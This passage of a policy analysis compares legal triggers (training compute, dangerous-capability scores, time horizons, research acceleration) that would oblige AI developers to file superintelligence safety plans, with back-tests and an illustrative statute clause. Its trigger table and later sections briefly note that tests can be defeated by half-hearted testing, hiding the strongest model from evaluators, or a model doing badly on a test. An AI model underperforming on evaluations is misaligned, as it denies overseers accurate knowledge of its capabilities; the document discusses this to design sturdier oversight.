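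As described in these accounts, none of the five proposals requires a developer to write a superintelligence safety plan, though some would create pressure to write one. A company that wanted permission for self-improving AI under Khanna's bill would presumably have to explain how it would keep control, and a regulator could ask for the same before approving a release. But a duty that depends on what a regulator asks for is much weaker than one written into the law.

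The waiting period would be a good place to add the duty. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, generously assuming that the rule started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. The lighter plan takes about 90 days to write. The law could require a company to publish a plan, or revise its existing one, before the wait ends, and bar the company from using the new model for capabilities research until it does.

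## Choosing and combining triggers: a worked draft

The figures from the previous sections fit into one table. The warning figures for dangerous capabilities are based on the assumption that danger arrives some time in 2027, and those for research acceleration come from the worked example.

| Trigger | Measurement error | Detection lag | Warning | Cheapest way round | Must the model try its best? |
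|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Small with the company's records; a factor of 2.2 on average from outside | None, if the company reports runs in advance | Potentially years, but nobody knows how many | Distil another developer's model | No |
| Dangerous capabilities | About two points on a virology score, but far more on what the score means | None for the company's own finding; about four months for outside confirmation | 19 to 31 months for biology, 4 to 16 for Critical hacking | Test half-heartedly | Yes |
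| Time horizon | A factor of two or more either way | 78 days for GPT-6 Astra | Depends on the line; each doubling takes about 3.6 months | Keep the strongest model internal | Yes |
| Research acceleration | 1.3 to 3 around an estimate of 2 | At least 113 days, if Anthropic had crossed by 15 July | 2.6 to 7.1 months at a line of 2 | Redefine the baseline | Mostly no |

None of the four triggers does well on every criterion. Compute is the easiest to check but the least informative about danger. The most informative is research acceleration, which is also the hardest to check. The triggers' weaknesses differ enough that a combination could work better than any one alone.

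### When each trigger would have fired

A back-test applies a rule to past events to see when it would have been triggered. The last column shows how much time a company would have had before danger arrives, if it arrives during 2027.

| Line | Would have fired | Event | Months left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | March 2023 (estimate) | Release of GPT-4 | 46 to 58 |
| 10^26 FLOP | February 2025 (estimate) | Release of Grok-3 | 22 to 34 |
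| First biology activation | 22 May 2025 | Anthropic applies ASL-3 | 19 to 31 |
| First hacking activation | February 2026 | OpenAI treats a model as High | 10 to 22 |
| One-day horizon (8 hours) | 20 February 2026 | METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 to 22 |
| Critical hacking | 1 September 2026 | OpenAI's finding on Astra | 4 to 16 |
| Research acceleration of 2 | 10 November 2026 | Anthropic's declaration | 2 to 14 |
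| One-week horizon (40 hours) | 20 November 2026 (estimate) | METR's figure for Astra | 1 to 13 |

The compute dates are estimates because they rely on Epoch AI's figures for models whose developers did not disclose their compute. They are also somewhat late, since a company finishes training a model before releasing it. The date for the one-week horizon is also an estimate because Faisal gives Astra's horizon only as about a work week. The date for the one-day horizon comes from METR's log of updates.

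The lighter plan takes 10.4 months to write and carry out. A company that started it at either compute line or at the biology activation would have finished before 2027. One that started in February 2026, at the first hacking activation or the one-day horizon, would finish around the beginning of 2027. The last three triggers in the table leave enough time only if danger comes in the second half of 2027.

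The 10^25 FLOP trigger came nearly 44 months before Anthropic's declaration. That is too early to require most of a plan, except for the security work that takes a long time.

The gap between the one-day horizon and the declaration is more useful. It lasted 263 days, long enough to write even the demanding plan and begin building what it requires. This suggests using the horizon to start the work and the acceleration to set its deadline.

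The last three triggers all fired within 80 days of one another, so a law using all three would get little more warning than one using a single trigger. Their order also depends partly on when each was detected. Anthropic may have reached double pace by 15 July, before OpenAI had any finding on Astra, but its declaration came ten weeks after OpenAI's.

The back-test covers only one history, and anyone choosing lines today knows how it went. It can show that a line would have been useless, but it is weak evidence that a line will work for the next developer.

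### Deciding when an uncertain estimate counts

When an estimate comes with an interval, a trigger can fire when the lower end, the central estimate, or the upper end reaches the threshold. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace gives a different result under each rule.

| Rule | Figure to compare with 2 | Has Anthropic crossed? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower end | 1.3 | No | Missing a real crossing |
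| Central estimate | 1.9 on the index, "about 2" overall | Depends on which estimate the rule uses | Both errors, about equally |
| Upper end | 3 | Yes | A false alarm |

The central rule makes the verdict depend on tiny differences, even though it looks like a fair compromise. In August, METR's figure from Anthropic's private report was 1.97, so a company could have avoided the trigger by 0.03 on a measure whose error is many times larger.

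Each rule also implies a view about which error is worse. Suppose a missed crossing does k times as much harm as a false alarm. The trigger should then fire when the chance that the company has crossed exceeds

1 / (1 + k)

The central rule triggers at a 50% chance that the line has been crossed, which makes sense if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad (k = 1). Using the upper end of a 95% interval lowers that threshold to 2.5%, which makes sense if a miss is 39 times as bad as a false alarm. Using the lower end raises it to 97.5%, which makes sense only if a false alarm is 39 times as bad as a miss. That could be true if the rule shuts down a company, but it is hard to believe if the rule only requires a document.

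Based on the index alone, there was about a 40% chance that Anthropic's pace was above 2. Anyone who thinks a miss is more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm should therefore have treated the line as crossed.

The choice of rule also greatly affects the time horizon. The next table applies the three rules to METR's published intervals, using the corrected figures for Opus 4.6.

| Rule | Horizon of 8 hours | Horizon of 40 hours |
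|---|---|---|
| Upper end | 19 December 2025 (Opus 4.5) | 20 February 2026 (Opus 4.6) |
| Central estimate | 20 February 2026 (Opus 4.6) | 20 November 2026 (Astra, estimate) |
| Lower end | 8 May 2026 (Mythos Preview) | Not yet (estimate) |

The upper-end rule fires 140 days before the lower-end rule for the eight-hour line and nine months before the central rule for the 40-hour line.

Bad measurement can set off the upper-end rule. When METR first measured Opus 4.5, its interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *The Autonomous Frontier* attributes that width to the limits of METR's tasks rather than to real doubt about whether the model could work for 20 hours. METR later revised the upper end to 10.4 hours, although the central estimate barely moved. An upper-end trigger at 16 hours would have fired on the original interval but not on the revised one. Discussing the range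 for Opus 4.6, Joel Becker of METR said the group was "increasingly nervous" about its measurements, according to Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*.

This also encourages a company that wants to avoid a false alarm to pay for more and longer test tasks, because better measurement narrows the interval. Under the lower-end rule, the same company would benefit from poor measurement.

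A drafter still has to say how wide the interval should be. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered 1.3 and 3 as figures that would not surprise it, so nobody can say exactly what probability they represent. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the upper end of an 80% interval would have been about 37 hours for Opus 4.6, compared with 66 hours for the 95% interval. Two auditors who both compared "the upper end" with the 40-hour line, but used different intervals, could have fired the trigger nine months apart.

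Writing the probability into the rule is clearer. Setting the trigger at a 10% chance of a crossing implies that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, which seems about right for a duty to plan. On METR's index interval, the 10% point for Anthropic's pace is about 2.4, so the acceleration line would still have fired.

### Any of the lines, or all of them?

A law with several triggers can require a plan when a company crosses any of them, all of them, or some number in between. Suppose there are three triggers, and each misses a real crossing 20% of the time and gives a false alarm in 10% of years without one. These rates are invented for illustration, and the calculation assumes the errors are independent.

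| Rule | Misses a real crossing | False alarm in a year without one |
|---|---|---|
| One trigger alone | 20% | 10% |
| Any of three | 0.8% | 27% |
| Two of three | 10% | 2.8% |
| All three | 49% | 0.1% |

The all-of rule misses almost half of real crossings, so it is unsuitable for planning. When a crossing has a 50% chance of happening in a given year, the any-of rule is better than two-of-three if a miss is more than about two and a half times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is nine times as bad, the any-of rule is still better unless the chance of a crossing that year is below about 22%. For a halt, where a false alarm does more harm, two-of-three is probably the better choice.

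A single definition can also contain an all-of rule. Anthropic's acceleration threshold, as Zinner sets it out, has four conditions that must all be met: two on the baseline, one on the cause and one on further acceleration. If an auditor correctly recognised each condition 90% of the time, and the errors were independent, the auditor would recognise a real crossing only 66% of the time.

IFP notes that in August 2026, Anthropic's own benchmarking showed a new, faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up. An any-of rule would have required a plan at that point, but an all-of rule would not yet have required one. METR's November assessment mostly supports the any-of result, though its estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models.

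The independence assumption is the weakest part of the calculation. A company that hides its best model from evaluators defeats the horizon test, the hacking test and the capabilities index at once. Suppose each trigger still misses 20% of real crossings overall, but in 10% of crossings something like this makes all three miss together. The any-of rule then misses about 10% of crossings instead of 0.8%, and a fourth test of the same kind would barely help. Adding a trigger that fails for different reasons, such as a chip-hour count or a calendar date, would help more.

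### Published proposals that combine triggers

Some rules already combine conditions. California requires only companies that meet both a compute test and a revenue test to publish a framework (an all-of rule). The EU treats a model as posing systemic risk if it exceeds a compute threshold or if the European Commission designates it (an any-of rule).

Scher and colleagues combine two compute thresholds with restrictions on research, because better algorithms would otherwise make a fixed compute limit less effective. Authorities would verify the research restrictions through interviews and whistleblowers, among other means, since a new algorithm would not show up in chip records. IFP wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to prepare guidelines that include risk thresholds and if-then commitments for automated research.

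The most detailed example is METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are behind the leaders. It starts with cheap tests of general ability and dangerous skills. A company moves to stricter measures if any of its models reaches any listed score, or if it has specially trained a model on chemical or biological data.

Under the stricter measures, the company repeats its full set of dangerous-capability tests whenever it trains a model with at least four times the effective compute of the last one tested, and at least every six months regardless. In Anthropic's example of an ordinary year, effective compute grows ninefold, so a fourfold increase takes about 7.6 months and the six-month rule applies first. At double that pace, a fourfold increase takes about 3.8 months and the compute rule applies first. The company therefore tests more often when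 progress speeds up, without having to measure the acceleration.

The template also requires a company to treat a model as having a dangerous capability unless the company can produce reasonably strong evidence that it doesn't. Before a company uses a model that has reached the automated research threshold, even internally, it must publish a plan to ensure that alignment techniques keep pace with capabilities. This requirement is very close to a planning trigger, but METR left the threshold blank for each company to fill in, and warns that the stricter measures may not be adequate for developers of the most advanced models.

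### An illustrative clause

The following text is illustrative and not taken from any law or bill. It borrows the any-of rule, the burden of proof and the calendar rule from METR's template. The numbers are placeholders that a regulator would need to check against companies' private data.

1. Coverage. This clause applies to any company that, with its affiliates, performs more than 10^27 operations in any 12 months on training, experiments, generating training data, and running AI that does AI research. The regulator may designate a smaller company whose models have similar abilities.
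2. Outline plan. A covered company must begin long-lead security work immediately, and file an outline plan within 90 days, once there is at least a 10% chance that one of its models has a 50% time horizon of eight hours on the regulator's tasks. A score of 159 on the Epoch Capabilities Index has the same effect. Internal models count.
3. Full plan. The company must file a full superintelligence safety plan within 60 days once there is at least a 10% chance that its AI capabilities are improving at twice the baseline pace. If the company goes six months without giving the regulator a usable estimate, the regulator treats this line as crossed.
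4. Backstop. Every covered company must file a full plan by 31 March 2027, whatever its measurements show, and must revise it every six months.

The coverage line is equivalent to about 63,000 H100 chips running at half speed for a year. It determines which companies the clause can apply to and does not measure danger. Because a company must meet it before anything else applies, setting it wrongly would disable the whole clause. The regulator therefore needs the power to designate companies below the line.

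The index score is a backup for when nobody has measured a model's horizon. It comes from Astra's score of 169 and horizon of about 40 hours, at the earlier rate of roughly 4.2 points per doubling of the horizon. The conversion is rough, but an index score can be available much sooner than a horizon measurement.

Suppose the clause had been in force since 2025, without its backstop, and Anthropic had been large enough for it to apply. The outline duty would have started on 19 December 2025, based on the interval METR first published for Opus 4.5, and the outline would have been due on 19 March 2026. Security work that took as long as Anthropic's current hardening goal would finish around mid-February 2027. The private estimate of 1.97 would have triggered the full plan by 14 August 2026, if the regulator had received that estimate with the risk report. The plan would have been due on 13 October,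 four weeks before Anthropic declared the crossing in its prospectus. These dates make the clause look better than they should, because its thresholds were chosen with the record in view.

If the clause took effect today, Anthropic would have to produce the full plan within 60 days. OpenAI would have to produce at least the outline, because Astra's horizon is well past eight hours. No one has published an assessment of OpenAI's pace comparable to METR's work at Anthropic, so OpenAI would have to supply an estimate or, after six months, be treated as having crossed the threshold, though the backstop would arrive before then.

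### What the calendar date adds

A fixed date has no measurement error or detection lag, and neither a company nor a model can delay it by doing badly on a test. It also limits what a company can gain by disputing the other triggers, since a successful dispute can delay the requirement only until that date.

The weakness of a date is that it doesn't change with the evidence. If progress slowed sharply, companies would still have to write a plan in March 2027 for systems that might be decades away, and if progress sped up, the date could be too late. The clause therefore also includes measured lines, which can bring the duty forward, and regular revisions, which let a company replace a plan that turns out to address the wrong systems.

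The lighter plan takes about 2.9 months to write, so a deadline of 31 March gives companies enough time only if the clause binds them by early January. Few legislatures could act that quickly. A more realistic statute would set the deadline at 90 days after it takes effect, and a company could voluntarily adopt the March date in the meantime.

### Objections to a combined trigger

The most obvious objection is that a law with four parts is complex, so it takes longer to negotiate and smaller companies may struggle to work out whether it applies to them. The coverage test helps, because most companies can tell that they are exempt once they know their compute total. A drafter can also remove lines that add little. Karnofsky left some capabilities off his list of tripwires because another tripwire would serve as a proxy or an early warning. The illustrative clause has no biology or hacking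 line for the same reason.

I think the objection is still strong for a law aimed only at today's leaders. Anthropic has already crossed every measured threshold in the clause, so naming the companies and a date would work nearly as well. The measured thresholds are more useful for companies that catch up later, and for a government that won't impose a duty without some evidence about each company.

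Another worry is that more lines mean more arguments. How serious this is depends heavily on how the law combines the lines. A company can escape an all-of rule by winning the argument about one line, but to escape an any-of rule it has to win the arguments about all of them. A company could still use disputes to gain time, so the duty should continue while the regulator considers an appeal. If the company eventually wins, it will have written a plan it was not required to write, which is a fairly small injustice.

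Companies may also favour whichever line they can most easily influence. In the illustrative clause, that is probably the acceleration line, because a company can dispute the baseline for months. A company might also file a thin outline early and treat it as the finished plan. The backstop and the six-month revisions limit both tactics, but they only guarantee that the company files something. A company determined to do as little as possible would file a bad plan by every deadline, whichever lines the clause used. The regulator would need the power to reject a plan and to restrict the company's capabilities research until it files an adequate one.
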